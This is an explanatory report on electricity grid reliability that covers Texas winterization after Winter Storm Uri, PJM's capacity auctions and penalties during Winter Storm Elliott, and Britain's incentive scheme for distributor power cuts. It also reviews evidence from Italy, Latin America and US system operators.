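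Gas companies got similar duties, but only for facilities that a state committee identifies as part of the electricity supply chain. These facilities can receive priority for electricity only if they have prepared for cold weather. Gruber and colleagues worried that this approach could leave out too much of the gas system, since gas failures contributed most to the shortages in their model.

The state also lowered its maximum wholesale price to $5,000 in January 2022. That protects customers from extreme bills but weakens the financial case for winter protection. In the earlier example, a plant that ran through a 106-hour freeze would now earn $265 million instead of $477 million. If such freezes come every thirty years, the expected revenue at a 5% discount rate is $136 million, less than the $225 million cost of winter protection. Texas now relies more on inspections than it did before,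 and less on high prices, to get plants ready for winter.

ERCOT got through the freezes of December 2022, January 2024 and February 2025 without ordering load shedding. Demand in the February 2025 freeze set a winter record of more than 80,000 megawatts, above the level it would probably have reached in 2021 without the outages. Better-protected plants probably helped, but Texas had also added a great deal of solar power and battery storage.

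None of those freezes was as demanding as the one in 2021, which was more unusual for its length than for its lowest temperature. Rice University's *February freeze analyzed one year later* (2022) notes that the Texas grid was designed to handle extreme demand only for relatively short periods. Batteries that can support the grid through a cold evening may be empty by the second day of a long freeze, when power plants and gas wells have to keep running.

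## Can payments and penalties make separate plant owners reliable?

In Texas, plant owners earn money only by selling electricity and short-term reserves. PJM, the largest system operator in the United States, also pays owners to keep their plants available and charges them a penalty if the plants fail in an emergency. The penalties are meant to make merchant generators bear more of what an outage costs customers.

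### How PJM buys capacity

PJM first sets a target for how much capacity it will need in a future year, which runs from June to May. The target is the forecast peak demand plus enough spare capacity to meet the usual one-in-ten-years standard. PJM measures the target in unforced capacity, which the American Public Power Association defines as a plant's maximum output adjusted for how reliably it should run when the grid is most at risk. The target for 2028/29 was about 156,000 megawatts.

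Owners then offer their capacity in an auction. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every accepted plant the price of the most expensive offer it needs. Suppose the target is 1,000 megawatts, and owners offer 500 at a daily price of $40 per megawatt, 400 at $90 and 300 at $200. PJM needs 100 of the megawatts offered at $200, so it pays every accepted plant $200 per megawatt. If a rule caps the price at $150, PJM can buy only 900 megawatts. In the real auction, PJM buys somewhat more than the target when capacity is cheap. A utility with enough capacity of its own can opt out.

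Plewes, Kline and colleagues (2026) explain in *Utility-Owned Generation as a Solution* that an owner who receives the payment has to offer its electricity in PJM's energy market and accept penalties if it does not perform. PJM charges the cost of the payments to the companies that supply customers, according to how much those customers use at the peak. A retailer therefore can't save money by leaving its rivals to pay for spare plants, which prevents much of the free-riding that Wolak described.

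### The polar vortex and the new penalties

In January 2014 a mass of Arctic air known as the polar vortex reached the eastern United States, and 22% of PJM's capacity failed at the worst point, about three times the usual winter rate. PJM had been paying the owners to keep these plants available, but they lost little when a plant failed and could often offer an acceptable excuse.

PJM responded with a reform called Capacity Performance, which took effect in 2016. Owners had to promise to perform all year, and PJM no longer excused failures caused by frozen pipes or missing gas deliveries. In return, owners could include the cost of firm fuel or winter protection in their offers. In the first main auction under the new rules, PJM paid about $165 per megawatt-day for the stricter commitment and $150 for a weaker one that it was phasing out. For a 100-megawatt plant, the difference was worth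 about $540,000 a year.

PJM bases the penalty on the net cost of new entry. This is what the owner of a new plant would need from the capacity market to break even, after counting its profits from selling electricity. The penalty for each megawatt-hour a plant fails to deliver is

net cost of new entry per megawatt-day × 365 ÷ 30

In most of PJM in 2022/23, the net cost of new entry was about $250, which gives a penalty of roughly $3,000 per megawatt-hour. Suppose a plant has committed 100 megawatts and delivers only 60 during a ten-hour emergency. If the grid needs everything that owners have promised, the plant is 40 megawatts short and the penalty is

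40 × 10 × $3,000 = $1.2 million

The grid often needs only part of the promised capacity, so PJM reduces every plant's obligation in proportion. If the grid needs 80%, the plant should have delivered 80 megawatts, and the penalty falls to $600,000. PJM passes the penalty money to plants that delivered more than their share.

These sums are large compared with the payment for being available. At that year's price of $50 per megawatt-day in most of PJM, a 100-megawatt commitment earned about $1.8 million for the year.

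### Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022 was the first wide test of the penalties, according to the American Public Power Association. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott FAQ* (2023) puts forced outages at about 12,000 megawatts at the start of 23 December. By the next morning they reached about 47,000 megawatts, or 24% of capacity, slightly worse than in 2014.

Gas plants accounted for about 70% of the lost capacity. NGSA's *An Analysis of PJM’s Winter Storm Elliott Report* (2023) attributes 53% of the gas outages to equipment failure, 34% to a lack of fuel and 13% to other causes. NGSA represents gas suppliers, who would prefer to blame equipment, but its figures come from PJM's own investigation. *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm* (Malik, 2023) reports that more than 90% of the failing plants gave PJM less than an hour's notice or none at all.

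PJM assessed about $1.8 billion in penalties. Utility Dive reports that roughly 750 plants and other suppliers faced charges, which would have taken 83% of what they earned from the capacity market that year. Many owners challenged the charges, arguing among other things that PJM had handled the emergency badly. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Info* records that FERC approved a settlement of these complaints. The settlement cut the total by almost a third, to about $1.2 billion.

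### Why the penalties did not prevent the failures

Even a penalty equal to many years of spending on winter protection may not justify that spending if emergencies are rare. Suppose the heaters and insulation that would have prevented the $1.2 million penalty above cost $150,000 a year to maintain, so that the penalty equals eight years of maintenance. An owner who expects such an emergency every six years avoids an average of $200,000 a year in penalties by protecting the plant, which is more than the protection costs. An owner who expects one every twelve years avoids only $100,000 a year and does better financially to take the risk.

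Before Elliott, the second owner's view was easy to defend. Because PJM's formula divides by 30, a plant would have to fail throughout 30 hours of emergency in a year to lose the full cost of new entry. The reform had been in force for about six and a half years when Elliott arrived, and the storm produced about 23 hours of emergency across PJM. That averages three and a half hours a year, so the average yearly penalty for an unreliable plant was about an eighth of what 30 hours would have produced.

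As in Winter Storm Uri, some owners may also have wrongly believed their plants were ready, and a penalty gives owners little reason to fix weaknesses they haven't noticed. Protecting against a loss of gas supply was harder still, because firm delivery or backup oil costs far more than insulation.

Higher penalties would strengthen the incentive only up to the amount the owner can pay. Many merchant plants belong to companies that have few other assets and can go bankrupt, leaving part of the penalty unpaid. The settlement may have weakened the incentive further, because an owner who expects regulators to forgive a third of the next penalty will treat a $1.2 million penalty as $800,000.

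The penalties may still have prevented some plant failures, but nobody can observe what the same plants would have done under the old rules. PJM's outage rate also doesn't show whether owners ignored the incentive or tried to prepare and did it badly.

PJM made changes before the following winter, mainly to improve scheduling, plant performance and communication with plant owners. *PJM Preliminary Performance Review*, published by PA Environment Daily, reports 16,119 megawatts of forced outages during a storm in January 2024, about a third of the amount during Elliott. But the extreme cold that month reached mainly the western part of PJM, so the weather may explain more of the improvement than anything the owners did.

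### The utilities that cut off customers

FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) lists six companies that cut off customers while PJM avoided doing so:

- the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that owns plants and transmission lines and sells mainly to local distributors
- Duke Energy's two utilities in the Carolinas
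- LG&E/KU in Kentucky
- Dominion Energy South Carolina
- Santee Cooper, which belongs to the state of South Carolina

Together they cut more than 5,400 megawatts of demand at different times, the largest deliberate cut in the history of the eastern grid. TVA cut about 3,000 megawatts, and Duke's two utilities cut nearly 2,000 between them.

These companies owned both their plants and their transmission lines, and most had local customers who would blame them for a blackout, but they still ran short of power. Owning both therefore doesn't guarantee that a company will prepare well enough for extreme cold.

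The outage figures give no sign that PJM's penalties had made its plants unusually reliable. FERC and NERC found significant failures in every affected region. At the worst moment, 18% of capacity in the American part of the eastern grid was unavailable, including plants that were already out of service before the storm. PJM's rate of forced outages alone was 24%, although the 18% figure includes places where the storm was milder.

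Besides its customers' voluntary cuts in demand, PJM was helped by its large size and ample spare capacity. Owners in PJM closed 47,200 megawatts of plants between 2012 and 2022, but Plewes and colleagues count 35,300 megawatts of new gas plants over the same period, as well as new wind and solar farms, and demand hardly grew. So separate owners did build new plants, and PJM entered the storm with enough capacity to withstand losing nearly a quarter of it.

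The other regions also show no clear link between ownership and load shedding. Southern Company, whose utilities are integrated, avoided it, and so did the mostly integrated Midcontinent ISO and Southwest Power Pool.

The two systems also handled failures differently afterwards. PJM's formula assigned a charge to each plant that fell short, although the final amount took a year of argument to settle. An integrated utility faces no such formula, so a regulator has to decide whether it acted unreasonably. In December 2023 the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) was still trying to establish what had gone wrong at LG&E/KU. A regulator can examine poor planning that a formula would miss, but the company's shareholders may never pay anything.

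### Paying for what a plant is likely to deliver

PJM has since changed how much capacity each plant may sell. Under the old method, a gas plant that broke down 5% of the time on average could sell 95% of its maximum output. This exaggerated the value of plants that tend to fail together on the coldest morning of the year, because the method didn't account for breakdowns being linked to one another and to the weather.

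The new method, effective load carrying capability, estimates how much each type of plant will contribute in the hours when a shortage is most likely. To do this, PJM simulates many combinations of weather, demand and plant failures. The method gives less value to a gas plant that fails in the same cold as its neighbours than to one that breaks down at random, as the following simplified calculation shows.

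Suppose a 100-megawatt gas plant delivers 95 megawatts in risky summer hours and 60 in risky winter hours, and that 80% of the risk falls in winter. Its credit is

0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67 megawatts

At a price of $325 per megawatt-day, the plant earns about $3.3 million less a year than it would with the old credit of 95 megawatts. If better protection raises its winter output to 80 megawatts, its credit rises to 83 megawatts and its income rises by about $1.9 million a year. The owner receives this extra income even in years without an emergency, so a cautious investor or lender values it more than avoiding a penalty that may never be charged.

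PA Environment Daily (2023) reports that PJM, after investigating Elliott, recommended cutting the winter credit for gas plants from 95% to between 63% and 76%. In January 2024 FERC approved the new method of setting this credit, and PJM first used it in the auction for 2025/26.

The method has its own weaknesses. PJM starts from a rating for each type of plant and adjusts it for each plant's record, so an owner who pays for new insulation may wait years for a cold spell severe enough to show it works. The results also depend heavily on a few storms and on the model. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Full of Cold Air* that errors in the model PJM uses to set its reserves cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for a company that sells access to a rival version of the model, so they have a commercial interest in finding fault with PJM's. But their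 complaint shows how much money can depend on assumptions about events that happen once in several years.

### Prices at the cap, and still too few plants

PJM no longer has a surplus. Plewes and colleagues report that in its 2026 forecast, PJM expects peak demand to rise from 153,000 to 222,000 megawatts over ten years, mainly because of data centres. Peak demand had previously grown by about 0.7% a year. The capacity price has risen more than tenfold.

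| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt-day | Capacity compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $29 | above |
| 2025 | $270 | above |
| 2026 | $329 (cap) | just enough |
| 2027 | $333 (cap) | about 6,500 megawatts short |
| 2028 | $325 (cap) | 6,831 megawatts short |

The price for 2025 was also the first to reflect the new capacity credits, so demand growth can't explain the whole jump. PJM agreed the later caps with the governors of its 13 states and FERC to limit customers' bills. The shortfall for 2027 was the first since the market began in 2007. PJM (2026) announced the result for 2028 in July. Missing the target means that the risk of blackouts is higher than the one-in-ten-years standard allows, not that blackouts are certain.

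PJM's independent market monitor estimates that data centres were responsible for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four capacity auctions (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Much of this money goes to existing plants, because every accepted plant receives the same price. In the auction for 2026/27, owners offered nearly 2,700 megawatts of new plants and upgrades, while PJM raised its forecast of peak demand by more than 5,400 megawatts.

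The cap led PJM to reject few of the offers it received. In the auction for 2027/28, PJM turned down about 810 megawatts, only an eighth of the shortfall, because the owners wanted more than the cap. The cap probably did more harm by discouraging investors from proposing new projects. A new gas plant needs decades of income, and even an investor who liked the current price would have to guess the price after the agreed caps expire. New plants also have to wait for equipment and a grid connection, and a higher price can't remove those delays quickly.

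In *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026), Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy said that the current system neither brings in new plants nor reduces demand. She warned of "an intervention doom loop", in which each emergency measure makes future prices harder to predict, discouraging investors and creating a need for another measure.

### An emergency purchase

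PJM's latest emergency measure is a one-off purchase of capacity. FERC largely accepted the plan in September 2026 but suspended it for five months to settle some disputes. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) describes the revision PJM filed in October. Bidding for commitments of up to 15 years would begin on 1 March 2027. PJM would pay an average of at most $555 per megawatt-day, 71% more than the cap in the latest auction. Private contracts between large users and plant owners would reduce the amount PJM has to buy.

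This is close to the remedy California lacked. A builder with a 15-year commitment doesn't have to guess next year's price and can borrow against the income. PJM wants to charge the cost to electricity suppliers according to the growth of large users in each area. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) likewise urges PJM to make large new users pay for the plants and grid equipment they need.

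The amount PJM needs is uncertain. In early November, analysts at the bank Jefferies estimated that the purchase might shrink from about 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630, because utilities had lowered their forecasts of large users' demand (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Developers often consider several sites for one data centre, and it is hard to know which one they will use.

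Exelon, which owns wires utilities across PJM, has asked FERC to order a "prompt" auction instead (Howland, 2026, *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes*). PJM designed its main auction to be held three years before the year it covers, although recent auctions have been held closer to that year. A prompt auction is held shortly before the year it covers, when forecasts are better. But it would leave no time to build a plant in response to the price, so investors would need some other reason to expect future income.

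### Should wires utilities own plants again?

Exelon and several other wires utilities also want states to let them build power plants and recover the cost through regulated rates. Exelon owned a large fleet of merchant plants until 2022, when it moved them into a separate company, Constellation. Exelon's chief executive, Calvin Butler, argues in Inside Climate News' *Utilities Want to Regain the Ability to Build Power Plants in PJM* that the market is not responding fast enough to higher prices.

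The best argument for the change is that someone has to be responsible for having enough plants. A utility and its state commission could plan several years ahead, and the utility could borrow more easily than a merchant developer because customers would repay the cost. It could also build plants that are valuable mainly as insurance. Plewes and colleagues, whose study Exelon commissioned, estimate that if utilities had built more plants in recent years, PJM's customers would save between $9.6 billion and $20 billion in 2028/29. They also estimate that the amount of electricity customers go without because of shortages would fall by 85%.

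The study doesn't show that ownership would produce those savings. It compares a system that is short of plants with one in which utilities foresaw the growth and finished additional plants in time. Merchant owners would have relieved the same shortage by building the same plants. The study assumes, without establishing, that utilities would have foreseen the demand when others did not, and would have built on time and at the expected cost.

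Some states in PJM's territory have integrated utilities, which allows a rough comparison with the restructured ones. PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) identifies two areas that could not import enough power in some emergencies to meet their projected needs. One is the territory of Dominion, an integrated utility in Virginia, and the other is in and around restructured Maryland. Integration did not prevent the problem in Dominion's territory, though this isn't a fair test of Dominion's planning because Virginia has an exceptional concentration of data centres.

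Opponents mostly object that customers would carry the risk. Suppose a utility builds a $1 billion plant for data centres that never open, and the plant earns only $40 million a year after running costs. With an 8% return and a forty-year life, the utility would collect $105 million in the first full year, so customers would have to cover the $65 million difference. If a merchant generator had built the plant, its investors would have borne the loss. Brian Lipman, who represents New Jersey's utility customers, objects that they would bear the risk of cost overruns and bad forecasts. If Jefferies is right about the new demand figures, a plant that looked necessary in August 2026 could have looked unnecessary by November.

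Regulated plants might also drive merchant ones away. The Energy and Policy Institute's *Utilities lobby for re-regulation across PJM* argues that plants with guaranteed income can push down market prices and discourage merchant developers, who have no such guarantee. In that case, part of the utilities' new capacity would replace plants that someone else would have built. The institute criticizes the utilities, but the mechanism is plausible. LS Power, a merchant generator, says it and its competitors are already investing heavily, though it has an interest in keeping utilities out.

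A 2025 Pennsylvania bill would let utilities own plants if regulators found that this would save customers money. Maryland's state commission can already let a utility build plants to meet long-term demand, and the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 1404* (2026), introduced in February, would give utilities broader authority. New Jersey involved the state more directly. The New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Gov. Sherrill Signs Bill Directing New Nuclear Power Construction* (2026) describes a July 2026 law that directs the state's utility board to seek proposals for at least one new nuclear plant.

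Long contracts could provide some of the same security without a change of ownership. Duquesne Light, a Pennsylvania wires utility, told the Energy and Policy Institute that it was neutral on utility ownership and was interested in agreements of more than ten years to buy power from new plants. Customers would still pay if demand fell short of the forecast, just as they would for a utility's own plant. But developers would compete for the contract, and if the contract fixed the price, the winner would pay for any construction cost overruns.

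## Can a regulator pay a separate network company for quality?

Local wires fail every day, so they give a regulator far more to measure than the emergencies in which PJM's penalties apply, which may come years apart. Since 2002, Britain has adjusted the income of its electricity distributors according to how many power cuts their customers have and how long the cuts last. These companies own local wires but no large power plants, though some have parent companies that do.

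### Keeping the savings

When Britain privatised distribution in 1990, the regulator let each company's charges rise by inflation minus a fixed percentage, called X. Suppose a company can collect £300 million this year, inflation is 3% and X is 2%. Next year it can collect £303 million, whatever it spends. If it cuts £10 million a year of waste, it keeps that money until the regulator resets the cap. But it also keeps £10 million a year if it saves that amount by no longer trimming trees, and many of the resulting power cuts may come after the reset. As Spence's analysis of quality implies, the cap alone gave companies little reason to prefer cutting waste to cutting maintenance.

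The regulator first set guaranteed standards, which entitle individual customers to a payment when service falls below a fixed level. Today a distributor owes this payment if a fault in normal weather leaves a customer without power for more than 12 hours. A company that reconnected everybody after 11 hours would owe nothing under that standard, so the standard had little effect on ordinary power cuts, which the Interruptions Incentive Scheme has covered since 2002.

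Britain never tested a pure price cap for long. Joskow points out that in the 2000s, regulators combined the cap on British distributors with performance targets and reviews of companies' costs every few years.

### Turning minutes into money

The scheme has four steps:

1. Ofgem, the energy regulator, sets each company a target for interruptions per 100 customers and another for minutes lost per customer. These are close to SAIFI and SAIDI.
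2. The company records every interruption of three minutes or more. According to Ofgem's *RIIO-ED1 regulatory instructions and guidance* (2020), most distributors use a fault-reporting system that their trade association runs.
3. Ofgem multiplies the gap between target and result by a rate based on what a reliable supply is worth to customers.
4. A cap limits how much the company can gain or lose in a year.

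Ofgem's *ED3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2026) values lost supply at £24,040 per megawatt-hour for the rate from 2028. If a company has 2 million customers using an average of one kilowatt each, one minute without power for all of them is 33.3 megawatt-hours of lost supply, worth about £800,000. A company that received the full value would therefore pay up to £800,000 a year to reduce the average time its customers spend without power by one minute a year.

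The right rate also depends on who pays for the work. Ofgem makes customers share any overspending or underspending. If the improvement costs £1 million but is worth only £800,000, it should not go ahead. But if customers cover half the cost, the company pays only £500,000 and would do the work for an £800,000 reward. Halving the reward to £400,000 would correct this.

SP Energy Networks serves southern Scotland, Merseyside and north Wales. Ofgem's *Annual report* (2026) records that in 2024–25 the company met its targets for both interruptions and minutes lost in Scotland, but missed the target for minutes lost in Merseyside and north Wales. Its net reward across both areas was £2.1 million, or 8% of the maximum, which implies a cap of about £26 million.

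| Company, 2024–25 | Reward or penalty (£ million) | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| SP Energy Networks | +2.1 | 8% |
| SP Electricity North West | +0.4 | 3% |
| UK Power Networks | −0.4 | −1% |
| National Grid | −7.3 | −13% |
| SSEN | −7.0 | −26% |
| Northern Powergrid | −9.0 | −39% |

These results don't correspond to ownership. SP Energy Networks and SSEN both belong to groups that also own power plants, ScottishPower and SSE, but relative to the maximum reward, one had the best result and the other the second worst.

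### Did the payments reduce power cuts?

British customers lose power less often and for less time than they did when the scheme began. Ofgem sees clear progress in its figures for interruptions and minutes lost, which run from 2001–02, the year before the scheme, to 2024–25. The Energy Networks Association's *Energy networks customer service rated 9/10* reports that interruptions fell by 19% between 2015 and 2019–20. It also reports that the average power cut shortened from 39 minutes to 33, though those figures look more like minutes lost per customer.

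The improvement has not continued everywhere. National Grid's *Key performance targets* gives 59.01 interruptions per 100 customers in south-west England in 2024–25, against a target of 51.4. National Grid recorded 64.17 in 2025–26, against the same target.

It is hard to tell how much of the long-run progress the payments caused, because every British distributor joined the scheme at the same time, leaving no comparison group. Better record-keeping is unlikely to explain the fall, since American utilities that installed better systems tended to report more minutes lost. But companies have a financial reason to classify outages favourably. Ofgem's published results for 2024–25 exclude severe-weather outages based on the companies' own submissions, before Ofgem's final check.

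Automation probably explains much of the fall in recorded interruptions. Suppose a fault cuts off 1,000 customers, and a crew can reconnect 600 of them in 50 minutes by operating switches along the line. If remote-controlled switches reconnect those 600 in two minutes, they no longer count as interrupted. The recorded number of interruptions falls from 1,000 to 400, although all 1,000 customers still lost power. Most of the 600 would surely prefer two minutes to 50, so the improvement is real, but the figures overstate the fall in faults. If companies installed the switches to earn the scheme's rewards, the scheme caused that improvement, but they might have installed some anyway as the equipment became cheaper.

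The money paid out also doesn't measure the improvement. The company that is now National Grid's distribution business had promised customers 16% fewer power cuts by 2023. National Grid's *Network reliability* shows that by 2017–18 it had achieved a 27% reduction from its 2011–12 benchmark, and a 45% reduction in minutes lost. That might reflect excellent work or an easy promise. Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Electricity Distribution Summary Annual Report* (2025) puts the industry's combined reward for 2021–22 at £174 million. In 2023–24, after Ofgem had set tougher targets, the companies paid a net penalty of £29.7 million, followed by about £21 million in 2024–25. The tougher targets could have turned rewards into penalties without a collapse in reliability.

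There is also evidence that the payments were too small. Weiss and colleagues cite Jamasb, Orea and Pollitt (2012), who compared the British incentives with the estimated cost of preventing outages and concluded that the incentives were too weak to bring service to an economically efficient level. A company that responded sensibly to them would still have left some worthwhile work undone.

### Storm Arwen

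Storm Arwen hit Britain on 26 and 27 November 2021. About a million customers lost power, and some waited more than a week to get it back. Because the scheme largely excludes severe weather, it still paid the £174 million reward for the year that included the storm.

Ofgem excludes a storm if it causes more than eight times the average daily number of high-voltage faults in a company's area. If an area averages 20 faults a day, a storm that causes 150 faults counts in full, but one that causes 170 is excluded. The exclusion protects companies from paying for bad luck, but it can leave out most of the harm customers suffer in a year. If a storm leaves 200,000 of a company's 2 million customers without power for 30 hours, that is an average of 180 minutes per customer, more than five times the 33 minutes the trade association reported for 2019–20.

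During an excluded storm, a company's main financial reason to restore power quickly is to avoid the payments it owes if it misses the guaranteed standards. The deadline is 24 hours if faults are between eight and 13 times the daily average, and 48 hours above that. Ofgem doubts that these payments alone produce the best performance, especially as severe storms become more frequent and more people rely on electricity for heating and transport.

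Averages create a similar problem in ordinary weather. Reconnecting a town of 2,000 customers one hour sooner saves 120,000 customer-minutes, while reconnecting a hamlet of 20 customers ten hours sooner saves only 12,000. A company with one available crew would earn ten times as much by sending it to the town. That is often the right choice, but the same hamlet may come last every time. Ofgem separately funds improvements for the "worst-served" customers. Companies spent £3.1 million on these in 2023–24, compared with £131.1 million on wider resilience, such as flood protection and tree cutting.

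### The rules from 2028

The current price control runs until March 2028. Companies' plans for the following five years are due in December 2026, and Ofgem intends to approve the settlement by the end of 2027. It has already decided to keep the scheme and to use a single value for lost supply rather than one that varies with circumstances.

Ofgem has also made it easier to qualify as worst-served. Customers will still need at least 12 high-voltage interruptions over three years, but the minimum for each year will fall from two to one. Companies will have to identify the customers who suffer most from short or repeated interruptions and explain how they will help them. Ofgem decided not to add interruptions of under three minutes to the scheme, because a payment based on all customers would not direct help to those who suffer most, such as people who depend on medical equipment. It also rejected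 a national minimum standard of reliability, fearing that some companies would let their service fall to the minimum.

Ofgem has not yet settled how to treat storms. It may raise the threshold from eight to 13 times the daily average number of faults, which would bring moderately severe storms into the scheme. National Grid argues that the threshold already adjusts, because more faults raise the average. This is arithmetically correct, but it also means that a deteriorating network gets a higher threshold. SP Energy Networks objects that raising the multiple assumes networks will fail to keep up with the climate. Several companies wanted partial relief for less severe storms, so that relief would not start abruptly at the threshold. Ofgem refused, saying this would weaken the incentive to reconnect customers quickly.

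It has also not yet decided on planned interruptions, a separate incentive for cuts longer than 12 hours, or the overall strength of the scheme.

### Evidence from other countries

American utilities allow a comparison that Britain lacks, because some moved from cost-of-service regulation to price caps or similar plans in the 1990s and others did not. Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka (2010) studied them over the years 1993–1999. According to Weiss and colleagues' summary of the results, quality deteriorated under incentive regulation without adequate quality controls, but improved where regulators added quality standards backed by rewards or sanctions. Most sales of American power plants came at the end of this period or later, so separate ownership can't be the main reason for the deterioration.

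These American states did not choose their rules at random, and a commission that added quality standards may also have supervised its utilities more closely in other ways. Still, the results fit the theory well, and they suggest that the rate freezes many states adopted during restructuring put local service at greater risk than the sale of the plants did.

The next question is whether companies actually change their spending in response to the payments. Cambini, Fumagalli and Rondi, in *Incentives to Quality and Investment*, followed 115 zones of Italy's largest distributor, Enel Distribuzione, from 2004 to 2009. Italy paid 18 cents for each minute below the target per kilowatt of average household demand, and 36 cents per kilowatt of other demand. In a district averaging 20,000 kilowatts of household demand and 30,000 of other demand, a result five minutes better than the target would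 have earned

5 × (0.18 × 20,000 + 0.36 × 30,000) = €72,000

In the study, higher payments in one year predicted more capital spending later, but higher capital spending did not predict later payments. This suggests that the payments influenced investment, but timing alone does not prove it. Managers might have planned the work before they knew the result, or a zone's sales might have driven both the payments and the spending.

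When the researchers allowed for sales, cash flow and earlier investment, the overall effect of the payments was no longer statistically significant. Penalties were still followed by more investment, most clearly in the quarter of zones with the most minutes lost. Doubling the average penalty in those zones would raise yearly investment from 5.8% of the value of the zone's capital to about 6.3%. Rewards had a significant effect only in the quarter with the fewest minutes lost, and neither rewards nor penalties had a significant effect in the zones between. Cambini and colleagues suggest that managers took a reward as a sign that their service was already good enough. Regulators might therefore save money by limiting rewards and penalties to very good and very bad results, though a company just inside the range with no payments would then have less reason to keep its service from getting worse.

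Italian regulation also made investment unusually attractive. Customers covered the cost of capital, including a return, while a price cap applied to running costs. A distributor that had to bear more of the cost of new equipment might have responded less to the quality payments. Enel also belonged to the former national monopoly, so the study shows how a distributor reacts to payments but not how separation changes that reaction.

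The Latin American and Caribbean study by Weiss and colleagues covers more companies, in nine countries. It estimates that the financial incentives significantly reduced both the length and number of outages. The large average falls after the rules took effect are weaker evidence, because service in the region was improving over these years anyway. Brazil supplied 63 of the 143 companies, but the study dates Brazil's incentives to 2018 and its data end in 2019, so nearly half the sample had at most two years under the new rules. Private companies performed better on average than public ones, but the worst performers were also private, so private ownership did not remove the need to regulate quality.

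### When can a regulator pay for results?

The regulator has to pay for an outcome that it can measure and the company can't easily redefine. Minutes without power fit fairly well, because customers know when their lights go out. Very short cuts are harder to measure, and Ofgem still has to check whether different companies' figures for them are comparable. Any fixed definition also leaves something out, as the three-minute rule does.

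Paying for quality works only if failures are frequent enough for the results to reflect the company's work more than its luck. An area with 2 million customers and 50 interruptions per 100 customers a year has a million customer interruptions a year. Even so, National Grid's figure for south-west England rose by 9% in one year, and weather could easily cause a change of that size. Such swings partly cancel out over five years, but that is too short a period to judge protection against a disaster that happens once in thirty years. Managers who skimp on that protection may get good results for their whole careers.

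The company must also be able to pay. At £24,040 per megawatt-hour, the 180-minute storm in the earlier example would cost about £144 million, more than five times SP Energy Networks' maximum yearly reward. A regulator could raise the cap, but it needs the company to stay in business and keep investing. Joskow notes that private firms will not invest unless they expect to recover their reasonable costs. Investors facing a possible fine of that size would therefore want a higher return, which customers would have to fund.

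For storms, Ofgem therefore relies more on paying for specific work and checking that companies do it. It tracks the improvements companies promised after Storm Arwen, and their next plans must show how the network would cope with the climate expected in 2080. Ofgem must then judge in advance which work is worth doing, a decision companies would make themselves if they were paid for results.

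## Who keeps the grid stable when no one company owns it?

A regulator can pay each local distributor for its own results, but it can't divide the stability of the high-voltage grid into separate results for each company, because every large plant and line affects the others within seconds. Somebody has to coordinate them all, and in much of the United States that is a system operator that owns neither the plants nor the lines.

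### A day in the control room

The operator forecasts demand for each hour of the next day. Plant owners offer electricity at prices they choose, and the operator picks the cheapest combination that the lines can carry safely. It also holds some capacity in reserve, usually enough to replace the largest plant if it suddenly fails. During the day, it sends plants new instructions every few minutes because demand, wind and sunshine never quite match the forecast.

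If one transmission line fails, the remaining lines have to stay within their limits. Suppose two lines, each able to carry 500 megawatts, bring cheap power to a city that needs 700. If one failed, the other would have to carry the whole flow, so the operator limits imports to 500 megawatts and gets the other 200 from plants inside the city. If imported power costs $30 per megawatt-hour and local power costs $80, this precaution adds 200 × $50 = $10,000 an hour to the city's power costs.

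When power plants can't meet demand, the operator calls on its reserves, looks for more imports, asks customers to use less, and finally orders load shedding. An integrated utility did all of this with its own staff.

| Task | Integrated utility | Separate companies |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling plants | engineers rank the company's plants by estimated cost | owners bid in an auction |
| Holding reserves | managers keep some plants below full output | the operator buys reserves |
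| Supporting voltage | the control room instructs the company's plants | a written code sets each plant's duty |
| Timing repairs | the company makes one maintenance plan | owners ask the operator to approve dates |
| Cutting off customers | the company's staff open the switches | the operator gives the order and wires companies carry it out |

Inside one company, a dispatcher can ask a plant to run differently without first agreeing on a price. A separate owner will want to know who pays, and may neglect a duty if it is neither paid for doing it nor penalized for failing to. But common ownership solved this problem only within each company's territory. In 1999 the US grid had 98 areas that each chose which plants to run, and neighbouring areas had to negotiate with each other.

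### What shared dispatch saved

Cicala (2022), in *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation*, measured what happened when these areas gave up that choice. By 2012, 60 of the 98 had handed control of their transmission to an independent operator that selected plants by auction. The handovers took place overnight, on 15 dates, so Cicala could compare hourly costs between areas that had switched and areas that had not.

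The switch cut production costs by about 5%. Areas traded 25% more electricity with each other, and their savings from trade rose by 55%. The added cost of running expensive plants while cheaper ones stood idle fell by 16%. These estimates account for any losses from generators withholding power.

An operator running an auction can find trades that companies negotiating in pairs would miss. Suppose a line can carry 200 megawatts, and one company wants to sell 300 megawatts eastward. The line cannot carry that sale alone, but it can if another company sells 100 megawatts westward, because the line carries only the difference. The operator sees every offer, so it can arrange both sales at once.

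Selling power plants did not produce these savings. Cicala notes that most divestiture was over by 2001, while the median handover came in 2005, and that more than half of the areas kept cost-of-service regulation. The study is good evidence that a body can coordinate plants it does not own more cheaply than many integrated utilities can each run their own. It covers only the use of existing plants and does not measure outages or investment.

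### From voluntary rules to fines

Companies can't be made to trim their trees or train their staff through an auction. Until 2005, NERC, the industry's rule-making body, relied on peer pressure to get them to do so. During the 2003 blackout, the Midwest's coordinator had little authority over FirstEnergy. Congress then passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which made reliability standards enforceable. FERC chose NERC to write the standards, and the first 83 took effect in June 2007.

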